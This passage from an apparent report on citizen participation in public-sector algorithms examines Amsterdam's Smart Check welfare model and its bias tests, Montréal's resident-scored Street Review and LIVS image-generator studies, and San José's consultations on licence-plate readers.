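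Ridge writes in *People over Algorithms* that the quarter of sites that used to receive the fewest deliveries now receive twice as many as before the feature began. Ridge works for the platform and gives no comparison with sites that didn't have the feature, and doubling is easier from a low starting point. But the change is in the direction the 2018 simulation predicted.

The account of the tool doesn't mention votes or participants' models. Participants had helped choose the factors and largely set the target outcome for the experimental algorithm, but the charity was free to build something else. It had a sensible reason for leaving out data on food insecurity, which are patchy across the cities that use the platform. Still, distance and the time since the last donation are the two factors that the charity's staff had weighted most heavily in 2019. The ranking doesn't use food access,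 income or poverty, the factors to which the volunteer wanted to give more weight. Without a measure of poverty, the tool may not reproduce the simulated gains for poorer areas.

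## Amsterdam: a welfare screening model and its participation council

In March 2022 a council of welfare recipients and interest-group representatives advised Amsterdam to abandon Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch), a model for choosing which benefit applications to investigate. The city removed some of the inputs the council had criticised and continued the project. Twenty months later, after a pilot on real applicants, the city ended the project because it could not rule out discrimination.

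### What Smart Check did

When someone in Amsterdam applies for social assistance, a caseworker looks for irregularities and sends suspicious applications to an enforcement department. Investigators there can demand bank records, summon applicants or turn up at their homes, which may delay payment. They find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city. The figures appear in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the main report of a joint investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, the newspaper Trouw and MIT Technology Review.

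The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's sorting. Officials hoped for fewer investigations, with more of them ending in a rejection. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), they cared less about catching fraudsters than about keeping people out of debt, because anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. The city forecast that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. Officials also wanted to avoid repeating the national government's recent mistake. It had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of an algorithm, and resigned over it in 2021.

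The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations of welfare recipients to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy". The city admitted that this label, a proxy for whether someone was claiming money they weren't entitled to, was open to interpretation. If caseworkers had been too quick to suspect one group, the model would learn to flag that group too often.

The final model used 15 facts about each applicant, including assets, past benefits and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can be a proxy for ethnicity. They chose an "explainable boosting machine", which learns how each input affects the score and adds the effects together. Staff could therefore see how much each input, such as assets, contributed to an applicant's score. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

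A flag did not lead to an automatic refusal. According to the national Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, one enforcement employee checked whether the application needed investigating, a second investigated it, and someone in another department made the decision.

### What the Participation Council objected to

The Participation Council (*Participatieraad*) had up to 15 members and could advise the city on welfare whether or not officials had asked. The city's account, Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), describes the council's input on the model as valuable. The Smart Check team first came to the council in late 2021, about two years into the project. By then the team had settled the model's purpose, chosen its data, drawn up a list of inputs and tested for bias. The team presented this work to the council and answered questions.

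The council still opposed the experiment after two more meetings. "We distrusted it from the start," Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member, told the reporters. In its formal advice of March 2022, the council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". Openresearch.amsterdam lists three objections. The council argued that treating someone's year of birth as a sign of risk was discriminatory, and that processing every applicant's personal data was disproportionate when, by its figure, only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. It also objected that the city was using algorithms on its citizens without enough transparency or democratic control.

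The team dropped age and other variables that might lead to discrimination, used fewer inputs, and took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly. But it continued the project, and the council withdrew after being involved for six months.

The city could address the complaint about age by deleting a column, but not the complaint about proportionality, because even a perfectly fair model would still have processed everyone's data to find a few bad applications. Of the four decisions, the council therefore influenced only the training data, and only by having columns removed. Officials kept control of the target outcome, the action and the evaluation, so the council's role was only consultative.

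The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte were more favourable, and all approved the project. Elected politicians had little say at this stage, so the Participation Council had been right to worry about democratic control. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, learned of Smart Check in the month the pilot was due to start, and thought the city council was clearly "being informed" rather than asked to vote.

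### Choosing which errors to equalise

A model that never sees nationality can still treat nationalities differently, because other facts about a person are related to it. The city therefore checked the results by group, and had to decide what equal treatment meant. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original model:

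| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on every measure except the last. When the model flagged a Dutch applicant, it was more likely to be mistaken.

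Officials chose to equalise wrongful flags as a share of all applicants because they wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. They also considered equalising the share of flags that were wrong, but thought this measure was too focused on efficiency.

They could not have equalised every measure. The figures imply that reviewers had judged about 47 per cent of the Dutch applicants in these data worth investigating, and about 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants. If the city had cut wrongful flags among non-Dutch applicants to the Dutch level of 13.7 per cent while still correctly flagging the same people, 28 per cent of the flags on non-Dutch applicants would have been wrong, compared with 40 per cent for Dutch applicants. The gap in the last row would have grown from 6 percentage points to 12.

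### Reweighting the past cases

The original model was tested on recent applications in 2022, with no consequences for applicants. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The team tried to correct the nationality bias by changing how much each past case counted in training.

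An invented set of 100 past cases shows how this works. Half involve people with a Western nationality. Investigators judged 20 of those 50 cases worth investigating, and 30 of the other 50. One common method sets the weights so that nationality and outcome are no longer related:

| Past cases | Number | Weight of each | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 20 | 1.25 | 25 |
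| Western, not worth investigating | 30 | 0.83 | 25 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 30 | 0.83 | 25 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 20 | 1.25 | 25 |

In training, a mistake on a case with a weight of 1.25 counts about 50% more than a mistake on one with a weight of 0.83. An input that helped mainly because it correlated with nationality becomes much less useful. The weights don't change the facts about applicants or the labels, so a case that an investigator judged unfairly keeps its unfair label.

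In tests, reweighting made wrongful flags almost equal between Western and non-Western applicants, and between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, as the team had wanted. But Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. So did the gap between full-time parents and people without children, which the city had not checked. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate advising the city, warned officials that equal averages could also hide unfairness to smaller groups, such as women with a migration background.

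The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

### The pilot

The city tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications between April and August 2023. The pattern of errors changed again:

| Who screened the applications | Nationality more often wrongly flagged | Sex more often wrongly flagged |
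|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model in tests | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model in the pilot | Dutch | Women |

Women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The model also flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, though it was meant to flag fewer, and it was hardly better than they were at identifying applications that warranted investigation. The main accounts don't include the number of faulty applications it found.

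Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off was too low. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7 per cent of people. If the true shares were 50 per cent in training and 7 per cent in practice, and nothing else differed, a score of 0.56 would mean about a 9 per cent chance that an application was worth investigating. By the rule for housing inspections, a 9 per cent cut-off makes sense only if missing a faulty application is about ten times as bad as investigating someone needlessly. The city probably did not intend that trade-off, since it had designed Smart Check out of concern about needless investigations. It could easily have raised the cut-off, but the new bias was harder to explain.

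The city's account of the pilot is more favourable. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' account is probably more reliable on performance, since they give a detailed analysis and the city states only its conclusions. Because privacy law prevented the journalists from seeing individual records, they sent their tests to officials, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals, as Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains. Lighthouse Reports also says the model fully replaced the old screening during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two on the same applications.

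Both accounts of the model's bias could be right. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, about 22 per cent more. Even if the model treated men and women alike, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 15 per cent of the time. The real numbers may differ, but a pilot of this size could easily have been too small to show whether the model was biased.

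Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the model did not discriminate. He and others wanted about 12 more months of testing. De Zwart advised the city in early November 2023 to end the project, and Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended it later that month. The city council agreed the following April. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

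### A proper ending or an overruled objection

Supporters of the project can point out that the city did much of what people ask of governments that use algorithms. It chose an explainable model, consulted the people affected, tested for bias, disclosed its code to journalists and stopped when the results were bad. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, thinks any solution will involve trial and error, and asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff.

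De Zwart thinks the city used every tool of responsible AI on "something that is fundamentally a bad idea", because it is wrong to judge people by predictions from other people's past behaviour. IJmker's criticism is more political. She admired the care that staff had taken, but worried that all their protocols had obscured questions for politicians, such as whether the city should profile people at all. She also recalled a colleague's suggestion that the money could have paid for more staff to have personal contact with residents.

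The Participation Council influenced the design and may have made politicians more cautious, but it did not decide the outcome. The alderman stopped the project because the city could not rule out discrimination. If the pilot had shown equal errors and better performance, the project would presumably have continued against the Participation Council's advice. Openresearch.amsterdam nonetheless concludes that citizen participation played a crucial role, and that the city council's eventual concerns, which were indeed similar, reflected those of the Participation Council.

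The pilot's results gave some support to the council members' fear of discrimination, but they didn't prove the council right about everything. The members' argument about proportionality didn't depend on the results.

### Should the people affected be able to say no?

Amsterdam is the clearest case for letting people reject an algorithm altogether, because someone who needs welfare can't apply to another city instead. Testing the model on real applicants also exposes them to the harm the test is meant to detect. Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, says that you can only really establish discrimination after it has happened. Applicants therefore have a strong claim to be asked before a pilot includes them.

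People who don't receive benefits are also poor judges of what recipients will accept. *Automatically disadvantaged* (Max Planck Society, 2025) describes a survey of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain. Participants chose between, for example, waiting eight weeks for a human to decide a benefits claim and getting a faster decision from an AI system with a 5 to 30 per cent higher risk of wrongful refusal. Recipients were more sceptical of AI than non-recipients, who overestimated recipients' trust even when paid for accurate guesses. Telling participants that they could appeal to a human made little difference.

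These choices were hypothetical, made in other countries, and about a system that decides on benefits rather than one that selects applications for a check. But they suggest a problem for any charrette that recruits a cross-section of the city. About a fifth of the American sample received benefits, so a vote in a group like that could easily approve a system most recipients opposed.

The best argument against a right to reject is that the alternative may be worse. When Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, it went back to caseworkers whose own errors disproportionately affected women and Dutch applicants. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, said that going back was also a decision, though the city treated it as "a bit like no decision". Fifteen council members may also have poorly represented the views of roughly 35,000 recipients, some of whom might have welcomed a model that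 reduced needless investigations. De Koning doubts that the council would ever have backed Smart Check, because its members feared another scandal.

When asked about bias in the old system, Van der Vliet said the council had always called it discriminatory. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the constant paperwork, officials' distrust, and benefits that lagged behind the cost of living. De Zwart suggested an algorithm to find people who are entitled to assistance but haven't applied. It could use similar records to predict the opposite outcome, and the city could then offer those people money.

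Amnesty International thinks governments should not use AI for decisions of this kind, while Algorithm Audit, a Dutch nonprofit, would allow the profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions. *Hoe 'algoprudentie' kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes* (Meuwese, Parie and Voogt, 2024), by three scholars with ties to Algorithm Audit, uses Smart Check as one of its two cases. It argues that choosing a model's inputs, type and performance measures involves value judgements that general legal principles do not settle. It proposes "algoprudence", a growing collection of reasoned opinions on particular algorithms, written by groups outside the courts. A body like the Participation Council could cite these opinions as precedents, but they would not be binding.

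A limited veto seems easier to defend than an absolute one. If the affected group rejected a project, it could be halted until elected politicians had seen how the algorithm compared with the existing process and with other uses of the money, and had voted publicly to overrule the group. In Amsterdam, this would have brought the dispute to the city council in the spring of 2022, a year before the pilot. It would also have given officials a reason to visit the Participation Council before spending two years on a design.

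### A panel on scanning the streets

In 2024 the city's computer vision team set up a citizen panel for Responsible Scanning and Recognition, a project developing image recognition for public spaces. Amsterdam already has "scan cars", which photograph parked vehicles to find parking violations. The team had surveyed residents in August 2023 about using images from these cars, and it drew on their answers when it set up the panel. Fontes and Jansen (2025), in *Discussing AI and Ethics with Local Communities*, argue that urban AI reproduces value-laden pictures of city life, and that participation lets people deliberate on the values and trade-offs.

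Openresearch.amsterdam's *Citizen panel* describes residents working alongside experts and civil servants throughout research and development. The Participation Council, by contrast, had commented on a design that was well advanced. The panel should therefore have more chances to affect the system. Its members also have time to learn how the system works. The city accepts that this means working in depth with one group instead of hearing from many people.

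The two groups also addressed different questions. The panel discusses how to make scanning responsible, private and secure, which assumes that some scanning will happen. The Participation Council heard an explanation of Smart Check and said the city should not use it. Some of its members lived on the benefits in question, whereas almost anyone in Amsterdam might walk past a scan car. The panel may prove more influential than the council, but Openresearch.amsterdam does not report that it has changed any decision.

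Kars Alfrink, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, conceived the Vision Model Macroscope, a tool that could make such discussions more concrete. He and a group of designers built a prototype in nine days. In *A design approach towards participatory machine learning*, Noothout and van Kemenade describe an imagined future use in which scan cars look for rubbish left on the street and the software gives each detection a confidence score from 0 to 1. Residents gather round a tablet with a facilitator and move a slider to set the score above which the system reports a detection to city workers.

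Suppose there are 100 piles of rubbish. With a low limit, the system might report 90 of them along with 110 false alarms, so workers would check 200 reports. With a high limit, it might report only 40 piles and five false alarms. The tool shows this trade-off as a summary of the workload, as maps of three neighbourhoods and as individual photographs. Residents can see, for example, whether a limit that suits one neighbourhood leaves most of the rubbish in another unreported.

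Smart Check's cut-off of 0.56 was the same kind of setting, and accounts of the Participation Council's meetings do not mention any discussion of it. A slider might have shown that the cut-off would flag too many people, if the city had tested it on a realistic mix of applications. But the tool depends on knowing the right answers, and the "right" answer for a welfare application was a caseworker's opinion, whereas anyone can see whether a photograph shows a rubbish bag. The slider also gives people no way to reject the cars altogether. Alfrink was using the tool in a field study when Noothout and van Kemenade wrote about it.

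### After Smart Check

Amsterdam has continued to consult residents about AI. Officials held ten "Socratic design" dialogues, in which people examine the assumptions behind a problem, to inform a general vision of AI in the city. These allow broader questions than the Smart Check meetings, but they are not about any particular system. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* tells city staff to be clear from the start about what residents can influence and what will happen to their input, which is more honest than leaving people to guess. This is still consultation, and the guidelines accept that the final decision will sometimes go against residents' input.

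The Participation Council ceased to exist in 2024, and the city now has a successor, the *Adviesraad*. Its rules, published in the city's gazette, Gemeenteblad (2025), bar people whose membership of the old council has ended, so van der Vliet and her colleagues cannot join and pass on what they learned from dealing with Smart Check. An October amendment, Gemeenteblad's *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet* (2025), reserves at least six of a maximum of 12 seats for welfare clients or representatives of their organisations.

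Bodaar said in 2025 that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. Caseworkers do the screening, and the city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in it. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie*, a 2024 draft letter to the city council, says that a second person checks every decision on an application and that staff can take a course on working without prejudice. Neither measure would reveal a pattern across thousands of applications the way the Smart Check team's test of the caseworkers did.

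## Montréal: residents define and rate what makes a street inclusive

Montréal residents supplied the criteria for Street Review, a model that scores streets, and the scores it was trained on. They had more influence than Amsterdam's Participation Council, which first saw Smart Check about two years into its design. But Street Review is a university research project, so it affects fewer people.

In the same research programme, residents compared computer-generated pictures of public spaces. In both studies people often disagreed or couldn't choose. The lead researcher, Rashid Mushkani, thinks a city should record such results instead of averaging them away.

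### Four criteria from 28 interviews

For *Street review*, Mushkani and Koseki (2025) contacted more than 100 community organisations and prioritised people planners often overlook. They interviewed 13 older people, eight young adults, five LGBTQ+ people and two people with impaired mobility. They asked about favourite and least favourite public spaces and about what makes a street or park work.

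The interviews produced more than 600 descriptions of streets, which the researchers grouped into four criteria:

- accessibility, such as continuous pavements and manageable crossings
- aesthetics, such as greenery and cleanliness
- practicality, such as clear signs and useful amenities
- inclusivity, meaning whether different people feel safe, accepted and represented

So the raw material came from residents, but the researchers decided how to sort it.

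Accessibility and safety made up 46 per cent of the statements from the two people with impaired mobility, but only 14 per cent of those from young adults, who talked more about looks and upkeep. Police on the street reassured some people and made others feel excluded. A model with one definition of a safe street would reflect only one of these views.

### Scoring alone, then together

The researchers chose 20 streets that varied in income, density, age and greenery. They marked three points on each street and used two photographs from opposite angles for each point, for a total of 120 images. Twelve of the interviewees then joined one of three focus groups, each lasting about three hours.

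Participants first scored the images alone, from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent) on each criterion. They then explained their scores to one another and agreed on a shared score. Scoring alone first is useful because it records each person's opinion before confident speakers can sway it.

The groups' shared scores agreed with each other more than the individuals' scores had on all four criteria. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between streets rather than between raters. A value of 1 means perfect agreement.

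Some of that improvement would have happened without any discussion, because averages are steadier than single opinions. If the correlation between individuals were 0.3, the correlation between the averages of groups of four would be

(4 × 0.3) / (1 + 3 × 0.3) = 0.63,

even if nobody had changed their mind. But discussion did more than average the scores. Mushkani (2026), in *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism*, reports that some participants reinterpreted a criterion, noticed different details or revised an earlier score. Mushkani therefore treats the individual and group scores as two different kinds of evidence, and would keep both.

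Inclusivity remained the hardest criterion to agree on. In a separate exercise, 17 people ranked seven street images on 12 qualities, and their agreement on which were inclusive or practical was close to zero. *The urban right to AI*, Mushkani's doctoral thesis, reports that people disagreed more when images were dark or blurred, but still disagreed about inclusivity when the images were good.

### From 120 images to 45,000

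To train the model, the researchers took about 250 photographs at each of the 60 points, turning the camera through a full circle. They labelled each photograph with the residents' scores for that point, which produced 15,000 training images.

One program labels the parts of each image as pavement, building, vegetation and so on, and the researchers discard sky, road, vehicles and people. A second program learns to predict 28 scores from what is left. Four are the shared group scores. The other 24 are scores on the four criteria from each of six sets of residents: older women, older men, young women, young men, LGBTQ+ people and people with impaired mobility.

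The researchers judged the predictions by R², the share of the variation in residents' scores that the model accounts for:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is the residents' score for image i, ŷᵢ is the model's prediction and ȳ is the average score. R² is 0 for a model that always predicts the average and 1 for a perfect model. Suppose residents score three streets 1, 2 and 3, and the model predicts 1.3, 2.2 and 2.7. The squared errors add up to 0.22 and the squared distances from the average add up to 2, so R² is 1 − 0.22/2 = 0.89.

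Street Review's R² was also 0.89 on images held out of training. That is high for something as subjective as how a street feels, but it is based on very little data. The 15,000 images have only 60 independent sets of scores, because all the images from one point share the same scores. The researchers sensibly kept each point's images together when they divided the data into 70 per cent for training, 15 per cent for adjusting the model and 15 per cent for the final test, which therefore covered about nine places. Other points on the same streets may have been in the training data, which would make the test easier than predicting scores for an unfamiliar street.

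### What twelve raters can support

R² also measures only how closely the model's predictions match its raters' scores, however few or unusual those raters are. The study had 12 people across six groups of residents, so some groups were very small. Mushkani and Koseki report results for only two people with impaired mobility, who gave an average inclusivity score of about 1.8, compared with 2.3 from LGBTQ+ participants. The gap may reflect real barriers, since the two gave low scores to places with narrow or uneven pavements, but one of them may also have scored harshly in general.

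If people's average scores have a standard deviation of half a point, the standard error of an average from two people is 0.5/√2, or about 0.35 points. With 25 people it falls to 0.1. A city that wanted this precision for each of six separate groups would need 150 raters.

The researchers nonetheless applied the model to about 45,000 street images from Mapillary, a website where the public uploads photographs. They produced maps of the whole city, including one for people with impaired mobility. The maps show higher inclusivity in central districts than towards the edges. This matches what participants said about missing infrastructure, but bad photographs were also more common in outlying neighbourhoods, and the researchers kept them to avoid losing those areas. Some of the low scores may therefore be partly due to poor photographs.

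In residents' ratings, inclusivity correlated about equally with accessibility (0.55) and aesthetics (0.54), but in the model's predictions it correlated more strongly with aesthetics (0.64) than with accessibility (0.51). To see which features mattered most to the predictions, the researchers scrambled each one in turn and measured how far R² fell. Pavements and building fronts mattered most. Vegetation mattered little, although greenery had produced strong feelings in the focus groups. Because the model takes no account of people and can't detect verbal harassment, it will miss much of what residents meant by feeling welcome.

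The evidence is good enough for a planner to use the maps to choose streets to visit with people who might find them difficult. It can't establish what Montréal's wheelchair users think of 45,000 places. *The urban right to AI* recommends checking sites in person before making planning decisions, and rules out using the scores to justify punitive enforcement or to rank neighbourhoods without residents' interpretation.

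Street Review still gave residents unusual influence over two of the four decisions. Their descriptions shaped the target outcome, and their scores became the training data. The researchers kept control of the evaluation, and the remaining decision, what official action to take, did not arise.

### Comparing pictures of imaginary places

The second study, LIVS (Local Intersectional Visual Spaces), was about software that draws pictures from written descriptions. Planners can use the pictures to show residents what a new square might look like, so it matters whose idea of a good square the software reflects.

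For *LIVS* (2025), Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues worked with 30 community organisations over two years. Residents suggested 634 qualities of a good public space and helped merge and rank them until six criteria remained: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity. At another workshop, small teams of residents, computer scientists and architects wrote 440 descriptions of places for an image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, to draw. A language model generated about 2,900 more. The image generator produced up to 20 pictures for each description, and the researchers kept the four that differed most.

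Eighteen people compared the pictures in pairs. For each criterion, they moved a slider towards the better picture or left it in the middle. They saw only three of the six criteria at a time, because people in an early trial had found six at once too many. The study collected 37,710 usable comparisons.

The researchers used 35,510 of them to tune the generator with a method called direct preference optimisation. For each pair, the method tries to increase

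[log p_new(chosen) − log p_old(chosen)] − [log p_new(rejected) − log p_old(rejected)],

where p_old and p_new are the probabilities that the original and tuned generators would draw a given picture. (For an image generator, the software can only estimate them.) The tuned generator thus becomes more likely to draw pictures like the chosen one and less likely to draw pictures like the rejected one.

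The tuning method needs one winner per pair, so the researchers took a majority vote across the criteria. If someone preferred the left picture for safety and comfort but the right one for inclusivity, the left picture won and the vote discarded their preference on inclusivity. The researchers left neutral answers out of the tuning. Pittsburgh's food charity also built its models from choices between pairs, but it kept a separate model for each participant. LIVS combined everyone's choices to tune a single generator, an odd outcome for a project about preserving differences, as the researchers more or less admit.

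At a later workshop, 25 residents compared the tuned generator's pictures with the original's:

| Answer | Comparisons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned generator better | 700 | 33.3% |
| Original generator better | 300 | 14.3% |
| Neutral | 1,100 | 52.4% |

(The LIVS paper gives the total as 2,200, but its counts add up to 2,100.) When people did choose, they preferred the tuned generator 70 per cent of the time. It did best on comfort and invitingness, which had more definite answers in the training data. Neutral answers were most common for inclusivity and diversity.

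### Did the neutral answers mean anything?

Mushkani treats the 52 per cent of neutral answers as a finding, whereas a software company would probably be disappointed and tune the generator again. On this view, a neutral answer is evidence that the comparison is unsettled, either because people's values conflict or because the picture leaves out information they need. More tuning would then produce a false appearance of agreement, and the city should hold a discussion or look for other evidence.

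Weak tuning is a simpler explanation for many of the neutral answers. Both sets of pictures came from versions of the same generator. The tuned version drew clearer walkways and more seating but often left out ramps, tactile paving or signs in several languages. If neither picture has a ramp, a wheelchair user with firm views about ramps may reasonably rate them equal on accessibility. The instructions for the earlier comparisons told people to use the middle of the slider when neither picture fitted the criterion. Mushkani and colleagues wrote in the LIVS paper that the changes may have been "too subtle or inadequate".

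People also gave more neutral answers when two pictures looked alike or were badly drawn, and when a language model had written the description. But according to *The urban right to AI*, neutral answers about inclusivity and diversity remained common even when the pictures were clear and quite different. This is the best evidence for Mushkani's reading. It still doesn't show whether the neutral answers came from conflicting values or missing information, since nobody can see from a drawing of a square whether its security guards bother teenagers.

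Fatigue is harder to assess, but it seems unlikely to explain why about half of the answers were neutral. The workshop averaged 84 comparisons per person, and the researchers had earlier limited people to 90 in a session of about 25 minutes. Mushkani sets out a statistical model that would separate the effects of fatigue, similar pictures and the source of the description, but gives no estimates from it. The paper's 95 per cent range for the neutral share, 50.2 to 54.5 per cent, is probably too narrow because the calculation treats the 2,100 answers as independent when they came from only 25 people.

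An average score also can't distinguish a group that disagrees from one whose members can't choose. Suppose 100 residents compare two designs for a square. If 50 strongly prefer the first and 50 strongly prefer the second, the average is zero and the city has a political dispute. If all 100 leave the slider in the middle, the average is also zero, but the city can choose the cheaper design. Street Review is better evidence of real disagreement than LIVS because its participants gave definite scores that differed.

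The organisers of a charrette could put whatever drew strongly divided scores on the next day's agenda. If many answers were neutral, they could improve the drafts, perhaps after checking that people were still paying attention by including a few pairs with an obvious difference, such as a ramp in one picture and steps in the other.

### A "Right to AI" for cities

Mushkani's proposals for city governments began with a broader idea, the "Right to AI". Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that people affected by AI systems have a right to help shape and govern them. They took the idea from the French philosopher Henri Lefebvre, who argued in 1968 for a "right to the city" under which residents, and not only experts and markets, would shape urban life. Their suggestions include local AI councils and public audits.

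Mushkani later narrowed this to a procedural right that would apply when a city uses AI to score, map or draw public spaces. It has four main parts.

First, the city would report results by group wherever people disagree. A street that scores 3.5 with young men and 1.5 with wheelchair users would keep both scores instead of getting an average of 2.5. This is sensible but risky when groups are small, and only two raters had impaired mobility.

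The city would also keep a public "value register", a dated and numbered document that sorts each criterion into one of three classes. Officials could use a criterion as a benchmark if residents largely agreed on it. They would have to report a contested criterion separately for each group and discuss it before acting. The third class would hold criteria that the data can't show at all, such as harassment when the data are photographs. Based on the Montréal evidence, *The urban right to AI* describes accessibility as suitable for regular audits and inclusivity as a matter for discussion. A separate log would record who disagreed, their reasons and what the city did about it.

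Standing groups of residents, which Mushkani calls "deliberative cells", would update the register and would review systems for as long as those systems were in use. Unlike charrette participants, these groups would still be in place if the software changed two years later.

Finally, the city could pause a system, return to an earlier version or withdraw it. Reasons would include a cluster of complaints, use for an unapproved purpose, or a change in the data. The city could also pause a system that produces harmful pictures. For example, an image generator asked for a safe street may add police officers, which would make the street look less safe to some Montréal residents. The proposal would write audit rights and similar duties into contracts, which matters for cities that buy their systems, as San José does.

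Mushkani illustrates the rules with an invented street redesign. A planning department wants to use street scores to decide which stretches to make accessible first. Before it starts, a residents' group records which uses are forbidden and which criteria the department must report separately for each group. Later, complaints come from a neighbourhood with few street images. The residents' group recommends a pause, and the department suspends the scores or returns to an earlier version until it has fixed the problem.

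The residents' group could change the register, a form of delegated power, but it could only recommend pauses. Amsterdam's Participation Council was also a standing body, and the city continued with Smart Check against its advice. Mushkani's design would improve on that by requiring approval at set stages and letting residents complain and appeal, but a department or council committee would still have to be willing to stop its own project. Mushkani accepts that the scheme depends on cities sharing authority and paying for participation, and that officials could follow the procedures without responding to what residents say.

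The paper doesn't report that Montréal or any other city has adopted any of the four rules. It leaves open whether the residents' groups would stay representative over time and whether anyone would use the power to pause.

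## San José: public meetings on systems bought from vendors

The Montréal researchers could train their model on residents' scores because they were building it themselves. San José, California, bought its licence-plate readers from a company, so residents at its public meetings were discussing an existing product. They could still have a say in where the cameras stood and how long the police kept the photographs. In March 2026, less than two years after presenting its meetings as a success, the city set much stricter limits on the cameras, but by then it faced protests and a lawsuit.

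### What the city asked residents

A licence-plate reader photographs every passing car, turns the plate into text and checks it against lists of wanted vehicles. Police can also search the stored records. Gunshot detectors pick up bangs and alert the police to possible shootings. Chelsea Palacio of the city's information technology department told the federal event on participatory algorithm design in July 2024 that some residents had called the city's new technology a "privacy nightmare". The city responded with more public meetings, including some in underserved areas.

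The GSA slides from the event list two weeks' notice, publicity in several languages, transport, food and childcare. Palacio thought translation and partnerships with trusted nonprofits had worked best, but that scheduling and childcare still needed improvement. Officials explained how the systems worked, described their benefits, and asked for views on where to put them. The city published the comments, along with data on how it used the systems.

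According to the slides, public input guides how the city develops and uses its technology. But neither the slides nor the GSA notes, which ChatGPT compiled from a transcript, include an example of a camera that was moved or a rule that was changed because of a resident. They also give no details of what people said about gunshot detection. The presentation is good evidence that the city made its meetings easy to attend, but its evidence that they changed anything is weak.

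The evidence is better for a later project on object detection, software that recognises things in camera images. The city ran it with the research institute Data & Society, which describes it in *Gear Shift* (2025), by Young, Fox and colleagues. Two community organisations took part in sessions held in Spanish and Vietnamese, with interpreters present. The city also consulted a board of people who had experienced homelessness. Participants heard how the technology worked, then discussed their concerns and possible uses.

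The city reported that this feedback played a key role in limiting the software to road safety. In July 2024, the city had also been considering using the software to find illegal dumping. Data & Society helped to run the sessions, so its account isn't independent, but it describes a definite change that residents influenced while the city was deciding what to use the technology for.

### Thirty days instead of a year

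In April 2024 Mayor Matt Mahan installed the city's 235th camera from Flock Safety, an Atlanta company. *Why San José Leaders Embrace Flock* (Dodge, 2026), a critical account by a local technology journalist, reports that many residents supported the cameras at the time. Opinion changed about a year later, when the news site 404 Media reported that federal immigration agents were using data from Flock cameras. Palacio had credited the city's engagement with increasing trust, but Dodge's account suggests that this trust depended partly on people not yet knowing who else might use the data.

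Two nonprofits, the immigrant support group SIREN and the California branch of the Council on American-Islamic Relations (CAIR), sued the city over warrantless police searches of the records. The digital rights group EFF and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) represent them. EFF's page *SIREN and CAIR-CA v. San Jose* (2025) says the cameras collect millions of records a month.

On 10 March 2026 the city council voted unanimously to tighten the rules on Flock license plate readers. ABC7 News' *San Jose City Council approves plan to restrict Flock camera data, usage* reports that the plan cuts the time police keep the data from one year to 30 days and bans cameras around houses of worship and some health care facilities. Other agencies that request data must also meet new documentation and authentication requirements, according to CAIR. Police Chief Paul Joseph had asked for the main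 changes in a memo but also called the readers a crime-fighting "linchpin", according to GovTech's *San Jose PD Defends License Plate Cameras While Scaling Back Data Access*.

If the cameras photograph a car five times a day, the shorter period cuts the number of records police have of its movements from about 1,825 to 150. But police can still search those 150 without a warrant, which is why CAIR and SIREN found the changes insufficient. Local News Matters reported that some residents wanted the city to drop Flock altogether.

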